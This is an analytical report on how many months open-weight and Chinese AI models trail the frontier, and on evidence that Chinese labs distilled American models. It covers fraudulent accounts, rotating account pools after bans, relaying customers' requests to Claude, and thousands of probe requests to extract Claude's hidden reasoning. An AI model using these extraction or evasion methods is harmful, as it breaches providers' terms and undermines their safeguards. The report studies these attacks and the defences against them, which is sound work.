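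Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results come in, and this alone can change the estimated lag. DeepSeek-V3.2 was 2.2 points below OpenAI's o3 in the version used for the China estimate, but only 0.8 points below in the May 2026 version. Under the one-point rule, it now counts as matching o3, so the lag is measured from a later American model instead.

CAISI used ability estimates from 16 benchmarks and fitted its trend lines by least squares to the strongest American and Chinese models. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, while yaroslavvb put the same model 2.2 months behind. The estimates differ mostly because CAISI rated the model as less capable, giving a lot of weight to benchmarks on which DeepSeek did badly.

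### Cybersecurity and other single skills

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The four-month estimate comes from GLM-5.2's results on 70 short tasks. The seven-month estimate comes from longer simulated attacks, which the institute treats as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. The institute adds that its set-up probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly.

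Other estimates fall within that range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* rates Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model of October 2026, on a version of the ECI built for cybersecurity. Lyptus Research measured the length of tasks that models can complete and found open models 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder. Outside cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test in which models reason about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

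| Series | Comparison | Method | Period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open and closed | Average over score levels, near-ties count | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed | Daily average, near-ties count | January to May 2026 | 4 (6 if near-ties don't count) |
| 17 benchmarks | Open and closed | First model past each threshold | Spring 2026 | 4–6 public, 8–10 private |
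| Raschka | Open and closed | Nearest earlier model at or above | December 3, 2026 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | China and US | Daily average, ties within one point | 2023 to 2025 | 7 (range 4–14) |
| CAISI | China and US | Trend lines | April 2026 | 8 |
| AI Security Institute | Open and closed, cyber | Most similar earlier model | July 2026 | 4–7 |
| Barry | Open and closed, cyber | Level on a cyber index | October 2026 | 6–7 |

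### Kimi K3 in July 2026

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, its own results suggested that it had caught up. K3 beat OpenAI's week-old GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, though it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on only 12. But scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent skills, and that none covered cybersecurity or long documents. Independent indices put K3 between one and six months behind:

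| Index | Method | Compared with | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | Nearest model above | Fable 5, June 9 | 1.2 |
| Intelligence Index | Interpolation | Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | 1.5 |
| Intelligence Index | Nearest model below | Opus 4.8, May 28 | 1.6 |
| Intelligence Index | Trend lines | All leading models | 2.9 |
| Progress Index | Nearest model at or above | Closed models, from K3's weights release | 3.1 |
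| ECI | Nearest model above | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 5 | 4.4 |
| ECI | Nearest model below | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 5 | 5.3 |
| ECI | Trend lines | All leading models | 6.1 |

The Progress Index figure comes from Raschka and the rest from scaling01.

On the Intelligence Index, the trend lines give a lag of 2.9 months and the interpolation gives 1.5 months. They differ because K3 was well above the line through earlier Chinese models. The shorter estimate is better if K3 marked a lasting acceleration, while the longer one better describes the underlying lag if K3 was an unusually good release or one that suited the tests.

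The Intelligence Index and the ECI differ because their tests measure different things. Agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and K3 was good at both. The ECI gives more weight to tests that distinguish well between models. It also includes FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, where K3 still trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

Before K3 had enough benchmark results for an ECI score, scaling01 predicted a score of 158.3 from the Intelligence Index, using the usual relationship between the two. The score later calculated from benchmark results was 155.5. On Epoch AI's May scores, 158.3 would have meant a lag of 2.8 months, about half the lag implied by 155.5.

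Raschka's figure of 95 days counts back from the public release of K3's weights, which Moonshot had promised by July 27. Ninety-five days before July 27 is April 23, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Counting back from K3's announcement instead gives 84 days. This choice changes the estimate by only 11 days, far less than the choice of index does.

Noise in the score affects the estimated lag more than the choice between the nearest model above and the nearest below. The 90% confidence interval for K3's ECI ran from 153.9 to 158.2. At the bottom of that interval, the nearest closed model above K3 on Epoch AI's May scores is GPT-5.2 Pro, for a lag of 7.1 months. At the top, it is GPT-5.5, for a lag of 2.8 months. "5.3 months behind" is therefore much too precise, even for someone who fully trusts the ECI.

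Other evidence favours the longer estimates. NIST found that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in one simulated attack on a company network, about the same as the 16 completed by Opus 4.6, which was 5.3 months older. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi put K3 at least four months behind the frontier, with a median guess of six, and judged it closer to the frontier in post-training than in pretraining. Overall, the evidence suggests a lag of about five months for general ability and two or three for everyday coding and agent work.

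### When a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview

The forward-looking lag was longer. scaling01 extended the trend lines to an ECI of 161, the estimated score of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on April 7. The line through the best Chinese models reaches 161 on March 7, 2027, a lag of 11 months. Moonshot's line reaches it on December 23, 2026, a lag of 8.6 months, and Z.ai's on December 31, a lag of 8.8 months.

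Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same answer for Moonshot. K3 was 5.5 points short of 161, and Moonshot had been gaining 13.8 points a year, so at that rate it needed another 4.8 months. Mythos Preview was 3.3 months old when K3 came out, which brings the total lag to about eight months.

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 6.5 months after Mythos Preview was announced. Franzen describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with further post-training, so Moonshot didn't have to pretrain a new model. The 90% interval for when Moonshot would reach 161 began on November 7, and the interval for Chinese models as a whole began on December 28. If K3.1 Pro reached 161, it did so two weeks before the first interval began and two months before the second.

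It isn't clear that K3.1 Pro had reached an ECI of 161. It scored above Fable 5, whose ECI is 160, on the Progress Index. But K3 had done better on the Progress Index than on the ECI. Its Progress Index score seems to have matched that of GPT-5.5, which has an ECI of 158.2, while K3's own ECI was 2.7 points lower. If K3.1 Pro had a similar advantage, its ECI would be above 157, but not necessarily as high as 161. The forecasts for Moonshot and Z.ai also had central dates in late December, so they may still turn out about right.

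In cybersecurity, the follower clearly advanced faster than the general forecast implied. The AI Security Institute had warned in July that its estimate didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. K3.1 Pro's results against Mythos 5 suggest that it did so within about seven months.

Another projection, that Moonshot's trend line on the Intelligence Index would overtake Anthropic's in February 2027, has fared worse. In early December, K3.1 Pro was still more than ten points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes. Artificial Analysis had replaced many of the tests since the projection, so the comparison is inexact, but Moonshot now looks unlikely to overtake Anthropic by February. Both projections erred because they extended a line through a handful of releases.

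### What a lag in months leaves out

A follower's lag grows daily until it releases a better model. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, only because 29 days had passed. A series that records the lag only on release days therefore measures it at its low points.

K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot released its weights, and the weights of K3.1 Pro followed about 100 days later. If no other open-weight model had passed K3 in the meantime, the lag would have grown to 195 days before K3.1 Pro reduced it to 64. The average over those 100 days would have been about 145 days, or 4.8 months. This growth between releases helps explain why Epoch AI's daily averages are longer than most of Raschka's release-day figures.

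An unreleased model makes the true lag longer than the published one only if it reached the follower's level before any public model did. A public model reached K3's level before Mythos Preview did, so Mythos Preview made no difference to K3's backward-looking lag. It would lengthen the lag of a follower at the level of Fable 5. That follower's published lag would be counted from June 9, when Anthropic released Fable 5. Counting from the announcement of Mythos Preview would add two months, and counting from February 24, when Anthropic's employees got access to a version of it, would add 3.4 months.

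Followers have unreleased models too, so a fair comparison would need internal dates from both sides. scaling01 guesses that American developers' more thorough safety testing could add about a month to the gap. Cloutier and colleagues reply that such delays are not new. They count about 114 days between the likely end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable, compared with 218 for GPT-4. If they are right, unreleased models make the lag look too short in every period, and can't explain why followers seem to be catching up faster than before.

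The gap in ability can also widen while the lag in months stays constant. Before reasoning models, the frontier gained about 6 ECI points a year, so a four-month lead equaled 2 points. At the newer rate of 14 points a year, the same lead equals 4.7 points. When Epoch AI launched the index, it said that a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the length of task a model could complete. By that rule, a model four months ahead could once complete tasks about a third longer, and can now complete tasks almost twice as long.

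The exact size of the acceleration is uncertain. In another estimate, Epoch AI fitted a single change in speed to all frontier models and found that progress became 90% faster in April 2024. Either way, each month of lag now represents a larger gap in ability than it did in 2023.

### Is the lag shrinking?

In late 2026 the lag looks roughly stable, at three to eight months on most broad measures. There is good evidence that open-weight and Chinese developers are still behind by months rather than years, but only weak evidence on whether the lag is growing or shrinking.

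Epoch AI's estimate of the lag for open-weight models rose from three months to four, but Epoch changed its method in between, and the confidence interval for the earlier estimate extended to 5.3 months. CAISI put GLM-5.2 six months behind in June, compared with eight for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, but it had also changed its tests. The AI Security Institute measured both periods itself and provides the clearest sign that the lag is shrinking. Most of that reduction came before mid-2026, and in December the institute concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

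Longer series show different trends in the lag. In yaroslavvb's data, it fell from almost ten months at the end of 2024 to between two and three and a half months. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, the lag was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and then grew on both public and private tests. The trend lines for the ECI also diverged slowly in July. A likely reason for the difference is that the Intelligence Index rewards the coding and agent skills in which Chinese developers have improved most, and that its current version is a noisy measure of older models.

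There are also few independent observations, because only a few releases a year set a new open-weight record, and each can move the lag by several months. If one developer postponed a release by a month, a release-day figure would change by as much as the entire rise in Epoch AI's average from 2025 to 2026. A real trend of a month or two per year could not yet be detected.

None of these series shows how the followers caught up. Open-weight developers include Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as well as Chinese companies, and a model in either comparison may have learned from a rival's outputs, its developer's own reinforcement learning, or both. scaling01 tried to date the start of large-scale distillation from the speed of progress on the Intelligence Index, and found that Chinese developers had been improving faster than American ones since about August to October 2025. But scaling01 doesn't consider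 this a good estimate. Catching up may be easier than leading, developers can tune their models to a well-known index, and the comparison singled out the two fastest-growing Chinese companies.

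## Evidence that deployed models were distilled, and what it explains

Companies that run teacher models log who uses them and for what. These logs are more direct evidence of distillation than capability scores, which can't show what text a developer trained on. Followers' own papers and patents add to this evidence, as does the behaviour of their finished models, though that behaviour is easier to misread. Together, these sources leave little doubt that several Chinese developers trained on American models' outputs, but it is much harder to tell how many months this saved them.

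### What the providers logged

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of covertly harvesting Claude's outputs to train their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) puts the total at over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the traffic came through resellers and accounts under false identities. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through network addresses, details in the requests and reports from other companies that had seen the same users. Some of the request details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

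Later disclosures were much larger. In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. By September it had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese labs. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives counts for five of them. The daily averages below are calculated from those counts and the earlier figures.

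| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Not stated | 150,000 | – | February |
| Moonshot | Not stated | 3.4 million | – | February |
| MiniMax | Not stated | 13 million | – | February |
| Alibaba | April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | 640,000 | June |
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million | September |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 | September |
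| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 | September |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 | September |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 | September |

The two Alibaba figures overlap, so adding them would double-count some exchanges. They also imply at least 122 million exchanges between June 6 and July 31, or 2.2 million a day, more than three times the earlier rate. Either Alibaba sped up around the time Anthropic accused it, or Anthropic later recognised traffic it had missed. If Anthropic had missed that much, the other counts may also be far too low.

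An exchange is also not necessarily a training example. Anthropic says that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, presented Claude's answers to them as Kimi's, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Alibaba had Claude help with its training infrastructure and research on model design. Such help would speed up a follower even if it never trained on Claude's output.

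Wildeford and Bearman note in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that OpenAI and Google also published evidence of such campaigns in February, and that OpenAI described attempts to recreate its whole training pipeline. On September 30, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

The US government made the broadest accusation. On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published a joint advisory on "Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies". It names six Chinese companies and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. Its details are less convincing than Anthropic's. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after DeepSeek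 released R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models. As written, the list can't explain how DeepSeek caught up with o1.

The advisory also asserts that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, which is long enough to fine-tune a nearly finished model on new text but far too short to build a model around that text. Lambert thinks Fable 5 had no effect on K3. Anthropic's September report names only Zhipu as having tried to distil Fable, and says most of the requests that Moonshot relayed went to the older Opus models.

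The accused side has mostly objected to the charge in general terms. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when China's Global Times covered the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who called distillation a common industry technique and the accusation an attempt to hold China back. SenseTime is one of the seven labs in Anthropic's September report.

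Outsiders can't inspect the logs, and Anthropic has an interest in how people read them, since its February post uses them to argue for export controls on chips. But the accounts are detailed and come from several companies, and none of these replies offers another explanation for the traffic. The logs are good evidence that followers collected a great deal of text from Claude, but weaker evidence about which models were trained on it. For example, Anthropic says Alibaba used the text for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but Qwen 3.6 Plus was already in wide use in early April, before the period covered by either Alibaba count.

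### What Chinese documents describe

Followers also describe the practice themselves. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, with software to automate it and specialist workers to prepare the data.

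The cases are modest. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on the resulting 10,750 examples. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to train a small model to coordinate AI agents.

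None of these projects produced a flagship model. Flagship models may depend less on the outputs of American models, or their developers may be less willing to disclose distillation. A university group risks little by naming the model it distilled, while a company that sells a competing model would be admitting to a breach of OpenAI's or Anthropic's terms of use. The documents show that the skills and tools for distillation are common in China, but not how much the leading developers rely on it.

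A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short of computing power because an American model only has to answer a hard question once, and the Chinese team can then train on that answer repeatedly. Chinese government documents also encourage distillation, mainly to get cheap models into factories, but they don't instruct companies to distil American models.

### Models that call themselves Claude

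When users ask some Chinese models what they are, the replies name Claude. In a post on the natolambert Substack, Lambert explains this as a side effect of fine-tuning on Claude's text. Training a model to predict the next token also teaches it which words tend to occur together, and text with Claude's way of reasoning sometimes contains Claude's name. Lambert thinks these replies come from training on Claude's reasoning in particular.

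The same result can have more innocent causes. The web contains many conversations with AI models and, as Beren notes, many of their reasoning traces, so a base model can be trained on them by accident, as DeepSeek's was on OpenAI's answers. A developer can also train on a public dataset, or on another open-weight model's outputs, without knowing that some of the text originally came from Claude.

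Given the relaying that Anthropic describes, a customer who asked Kimi its name through Moonshot's service may have been talking to Claude. The answer "Claude" would then be true, and would reveal nothing about how Moonshot trained Kimi. Testing the downloaded weights rules this out. Benchmarks have the same problem, since a tester who uses a developer's own service might unknowingly score a different model. CAISI avoided this with DeepSeek V4 Pro by running the weights on its own servers.

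How strongly a model calling itself Claude suggests distillation depends on how often undistilled models do the same. Suppose 60% of models fine-tuned on Claude's text call themselves Claude at least once in a long test, and 20% of other recent models do too. Someone who initially gave even odds that a model was distilled should raise them to three to one, or 75%, after seeing it call itself Claude in that test. If only 2% of the other models did so, the odds would be thirty to one. Nobody seems to have measured either rate, so a screenshot of one conversation is weak evidence.

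Similar style has the same problem, and it is also almost no evidence of how much ability the student model gained from its teacher. Students pick up a teacher's layout and tone very easily, and the early ChatGPT imitators did so while hardly improving on benchmarks. A close stylistic match does suggest that a developer used some of the teacher's text.

Reusing another model's weights can leave a label in the software that is much harder to dismiss than other traces, but distillation leaves no comparable label. In March 2026, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor launched a model called Composer 2. According to Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), developers found the name of a Kimi model in the tool's technical responses, and a co-founder then admitted that Composer 2 was built on Moonshot's open-weight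 Kimi K2.5. A Cursor employee said that only about a quarter of the compute had gone into the Kimi base.

### How much text changed hands

Shortly after the February disclosure, Interconnects assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, most of them by MiniMax. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 contained 20 billion tokens, and Lambert considers a set ten times that size reasonable. By that estimate, the February total was more than enough for one developer's whole fine-tuning stage, but at most 1.3% of the 30 trillion tokens on which Microsoft pretrained its model.

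By the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, the upper end of which is more than Microsoft used for mid-training. This estimate is probably too high. The three US agencies describe billions of tokens across millions of exchanges, which would be closer to a thousand tokens per exchange, or about 150 billion for Alibaba. Agents also reread the same material at every step, so much of the text in an exchange is repeated. But even 150 billion tokens is several times the size of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set.

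DeepSeek's case changed the most between February and September. In February, Interconnects judged DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter. That was reasonable, since DeepSeek had used 800,000 samples to distil R1 into small open models. In July, Anthropic counted 12.1 million exchanges from DeepSeek in two weeks, 15 times the number of those samples, so the argument that the volume was too small no longer applies.

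Having enough text from a teacher does not guarantee that the student improves much. In the experiments with small students, the gains from additional examples often shrank quickly after the first few thousand well-chosen ones. Interconnects adds that outputs from a strong teacher sometimes make a student worse, and that fitting them into an existing training recipe is a research problem.

Lambert also describes API access as a way for a developer short of chips to get more compute. The amount is small when counted in FLOP. If we assume, for illustration, that the teacher uses 100 billion parameters for each token, producing 400 billion tokens takes about $8 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, around 1% of what Microsoft used for pretraining and mid-training. Generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does, so the saving in chip time is larger than 1%, but still modest. Any large saving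 in time must therefore come from the content of the text rather than the compute used to generate it.

### The case that it matters a great deal

American companies and officials think distillation explains much of the progress of Chinese models. Anthropic wrote in its February post that the three labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The three US agencies say distillation makes development timelines "significantly shorter". A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap.

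Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science and technology office, accused foreign entities based mainly in China of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, in a memorandum (NSTM-4) dated April 23, 2026. He asked government and companies to share information and coordinate their defences, and proposed looking for ways to hold the foreign companies accountable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about distillation earlier that month through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Fudan University's account of the memorandum includes no estimate of how much time distillation saves.

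Wildeford and Bearman give the fullest argument. They point out that OpenAI and Anthropic have spent $18 billion on compute for research and development since 2024, and that a follower who trains on their models' outputs can skip some of that work. They think coding ability matters most, because a developer with a better coding agent can write training software, generate data and run experiments faster. A gain from distillation could then grow with each generation of models. They also worry that distillation makes Chinese developers look more independent than they are, which could lead American policymakers to overestimate them. But they concede that the size of the transfer is "unclear and disputed".

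Anthropic reported the most useful measurement in October, after training student models on outputs from Claude Opus 4.8 and testing them on SWE-Bench Verified. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the scores as 80.4% for the student trained on Claude's full reasoning and 71.8% for the one trained only on summaries. OpenAI found the same pattern in coding and defensive security, even after some reinforcement learning, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026).

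In Anthropic's experiment, access to the teacher's hidden reasoning helped the student solve 43 more tasks out of 500. The teacher's total contribution can't be calculated from this result because these reports include no score for the same student trained without a teacher. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, which had no teacher, scored 73.5% on the same test, slightly above the student that saw summaries. The comparison is rough because the models and test conditions were different, but it suggests that a good developer may get about as far alone as with summaries.

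The followers' persistence is evidence too. One lab sent more than 12,000 test requests to find out which would get Claude to reveal its reasoning, and when Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba soon moved to a second. But this shows only that they expected to gain more than they spent. Wildeford and Bearman describe the expected cost as trivial, so saving even a month would be reason enough.

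ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly forbade the company's researchers to distil rival models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, notes that Anthropic has not accused ByteDance of distillation, and that several smaller Chinese companies it did accuse have since overtaken ByteDance's models. We would expect this if distillation gave a large advantage. But this is only one company, the ban is known only from press reports, and ByteDance may have fallen behind because of its choice of products, researchers or model sizes.

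### What reinforcement learning leaves for a teacher to do

Lambert and Beren, who both train models, think these accounts greatly exaggerate the effect. Their main argument is that training on a teacher's text mostly gives a model an initial way of reasoning, and that the largest gains come afterwards from reinforcement learning. The teacher should therefore account for a smaller share of the final performance as developers put more compute into reinforcement learning, and Lambert believes this is already happening.

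Beren adds that a developer can even replace the starting examples with the model's own correct solutions. The model attempts each problem many times, a program keeps the correct attempts, and the developer fine-tunes the model on those. If a model solves a hard problem only 2% of the time, the probability of at least one correct solution in 100 attempts is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or 87%. This method wastes a lot of computing, since it discards 98 of every 100 attempts on average, but it needs no teacher. It fails only on problems that the model practically never solves. Lambert's example of where distillation probably does help, the research-level physics benchmark CritPt, is of this kind. American labs are far ahead on it, and a follower could use a frontier model's solutions to get started.

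Lambert also doubts that the strongest models make the best teachers. The OpenThoughts experiments, in which QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, support his view. If he is right, a follower that lost access to Claude could switch to an open-weight model with little loss.

Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters much the same, saying distillation was one factor along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Fudan University points to designs such as DeepSeek's sparse attention, which reduces the computation needed to process long documents and which no one could have learned from a rival model's answers. But it expects that losing access to rival models would suddenly raise the costs of late-stage training and cause a shortage of good synthetic data, at least in the short term.

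A teacher can do more than write examples, which weakens the argument from reinforcement learning. Beren himself says the hard part is building varied tasks with reliable checkers, and Anthropic's September report describes developers using Claude for this. Zhipu had it write tasks, supply solutions and set up tests. Xiaomi had it rebuild the software environments behind recorded coding sessions, and used the results for reinforcement learning as well as fine-tuning. Alibaba used it to help develop training environments. In February, DeepSeek was already using Claude to grade answers.

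Lambert replies that very few samples were graded, that model graders are unreliable, and that a follower couldn't afford to run the strongest models throughout reinforcement learning. This is persuasive for grading, which needs a judgement on every attempt. It is less persuasive for creating training tasks, because a developer pays for a good task once and its own model can then practise on it thousands of times. Neither side has measured how much of a follower's task collection came from a rival's model, which could matter more than how many reasoning traces the follower copied.

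### What happened when access changed

If distillation saves a lot of time, followers should fall further behind when they lose access to their teacher models. American companies have restricted access several times, which creates something like a natural experiment.

| Change in access | What followed | What complicates the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024: OpenAI hides o1's reasoning from the start | DeepSeek released R1 after 130 days | There was no earlier period with open access |
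| April 2026: Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview | Kimi K3.1 Pro apparently matched its hacking ability in about seven months | Comparable public models, such as GPT-5.5 |
| June 2026: Anthropic releases Fable 5 with strong cyber safeguards | Zhipu gave up on distilling its cyber skills and used other American models | The follower simply changed teachers |
| August to October 2026: Anthropic restricts access to Claude's reasoning | Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days behind, compared with 95 for K3 | Moonshot may have collected its data earlier |
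| By November 2026: OpenAI does the same for GPT-6.2 Astra | Too early to tell | New American chip restrictions in the same month |

The cyber case is the most informative about how followers respond to restrictions. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to distil Fable's hacking skills, found that the safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to another American company's best model, using the older Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. Anthropic later warned that GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos in hacking, as Ruberry reports. Evidently, one provider achieves little by restricting its model if a similar one is available elsewhere. This weakens every comparison in the table, because no event so far has cut off access to all the good teacher models at once.

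The autumn restrictions were the most serious. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that distillers harvest about 90 to 99% less data. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the same result as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. According to 许, Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts and turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. O’Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

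Even these cuts may leave followers with enough data for distillation. If Alibaba's traffic fell by 90%, it would still have about 15 million exchanges over three months, more than MiniMax's total in the February disclosure. After a 99% cut it would have 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of samples DeepSeek used for its small R1 models. Some limits also apply only to accounts opened after August 31. But the quality of the remaining data may matter more than the quantity, since the new defences are designed to protect the reasoning, which is the most useful part.

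It is too early to see whether the restrictions have affected the lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model in early December, and Moonshot could have collected much of the data for it before the restrictions. The first fair test will be models whose post-training began in late 2026.

The lag formula gives an idea of the effect to look for. If distillation had been cutting a follower's compute requirement by a factor of 3 and the restrictions reduced that to 1.5, the lag would grow by

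$$\frac{\ln(3/1.5)}{\ln(ag)}$$

years. That is 3.8 months if progress in methods and compute together is 9× a year, and 2.4 months if it is 30×. A single good release has moved the measured lag by as much, so one or two new models can't settle the question.

Chip supply will make the result harder to interpret. On November 16, the US government announced further limits on the chips that Chinese companies can buy. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, and attributes this jointly to export controls, the immaturity of Chinese chips and the crackdown on distillation. If the lag does reach nine months in 2027, it could be credited to either the chip controls or the crackdown on distillation.

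Older data have the same ambiguity. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, charts the gap between the best American and Chinese models on the ECI. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The US agencies say organised distillation had begun by late 2024, so the gap widened while the campaigns were under way. Distillation may still have helped, since American developers were scaling up reasoning models in the same months and the gap might have widened more without it. SCSP warns that benchmark data can't separate Chinese developers' own progress from gains due to distillation.

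### The estimate that is missing

To settle the dispute, one would need to know how many months sooner a developer reached some level by using rivals' outputs. That number has to be estimated, because nobody can observe when the same developer would have reached that level without them.

ByteDance could help separate the effect of the new restrictions from that of tighter chip supply. If it really doesn't distil, the restrictions should hardly affect it, whereas tighter chip supply should slow it down along with its competitors. Suppose the accused companies' average lag grows from five months to eight over the next year, and ByteDance's grows from seven to eight. Subtracting ByteDance's one-month increase from the others' three-month increase leaves two months that chips and other shared causes don't explain. The comparison would rest on one company, whose access to chips may differ from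 its rivals'. ByteDance might also benefit indirectly from distillation by training on open-weight models whose makers distilled Claude, which would make the restrictions' effect look too small.

A larger study could use records from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which know roughly how many tokens each follower took and in which weeks. Combined with the dates and held-out scores of the followers' next models, those records might show whether developers that took more tokens improved faster. The results would need careful interpretation, because a developer with a promising base model and a large budget may also distil more. The study would also measure the value of access as a whole, including help with coding and task-writing, unless the providers separated those uses in their logs.

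Nobody has published an estimate of how many months distillation saves. The US agencies say "significantly shorter" but give no figure, and Anthropic's experiment reports its result in points on a coding test. On the other side, Interconnects expects that any effect would be hard to measure as a time gap. The logs are consistent with a saving of either one month or six.

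## What market evidence says about the value of a lead

Whether distillation saves followers one month or six matters commercially only if a month's lead is worth a lot. Economists have long studied how quickly rivals copy other kinds of products. The prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 to list its shares also gave outsiders their first detailed look at its finances.

### Imitation in other industries

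Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981), in *Imitation Costs and Patents*, collected data on 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the northeastern United States. They compared what each product cost the innovator with what it cost to imitate legally, including factories and marketing. Mansfield later reported in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that imitation took, on average, about 65% of the innovator's money and 70% of its time.

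Imitation costs varied widely around the average. For about half the products, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much as the original. For one product in seven, it cost at least as much as the original, often because the innovator had know-how that no patent disclosed. For the 14 of the 48 products that had not yet been imitated, the figures are the innovating firms' own estimates.

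Patents gave limited protection. Rivals imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years, and the median patent raised the cost of imitation by 11%. The increase was about 30% for prescription drugs, because without a patent a rival could often work out a drug's composition quickly and cheaply. A model sold through an API is similar to an unpatented drug, since the product itself helps rivals copy it, while the training recipe is closer to undisclosed know-how.

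Mansfield's 70% is the average ratio of the imitator's project time, from first research to launch, to the innovator's, so it doesn't measure the lag after release. If a leader needs 12 months to build a model and a follower with the average ratio starts on release day, the follower launches 8.4 months later. If the follower started four months earlier, the lag is 4.4 months. The lags of three to eight months seen in AI are therefore consistent with followers that imitated at an ordinary speed but started before the leader's release.

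Most of these firms kept innovating because they expected a new product to be profitable even if imitators appeared within a few years, but AI developers face imitators within months.

### When a lead pays for itself

Let $m$ be the extra margin a developer earns each month because its model is better than anything else on sale, $T$ the number of months until a rival matches it, and $K$ the extra cost of getting there first. The lead pays if

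$$mT > K$$

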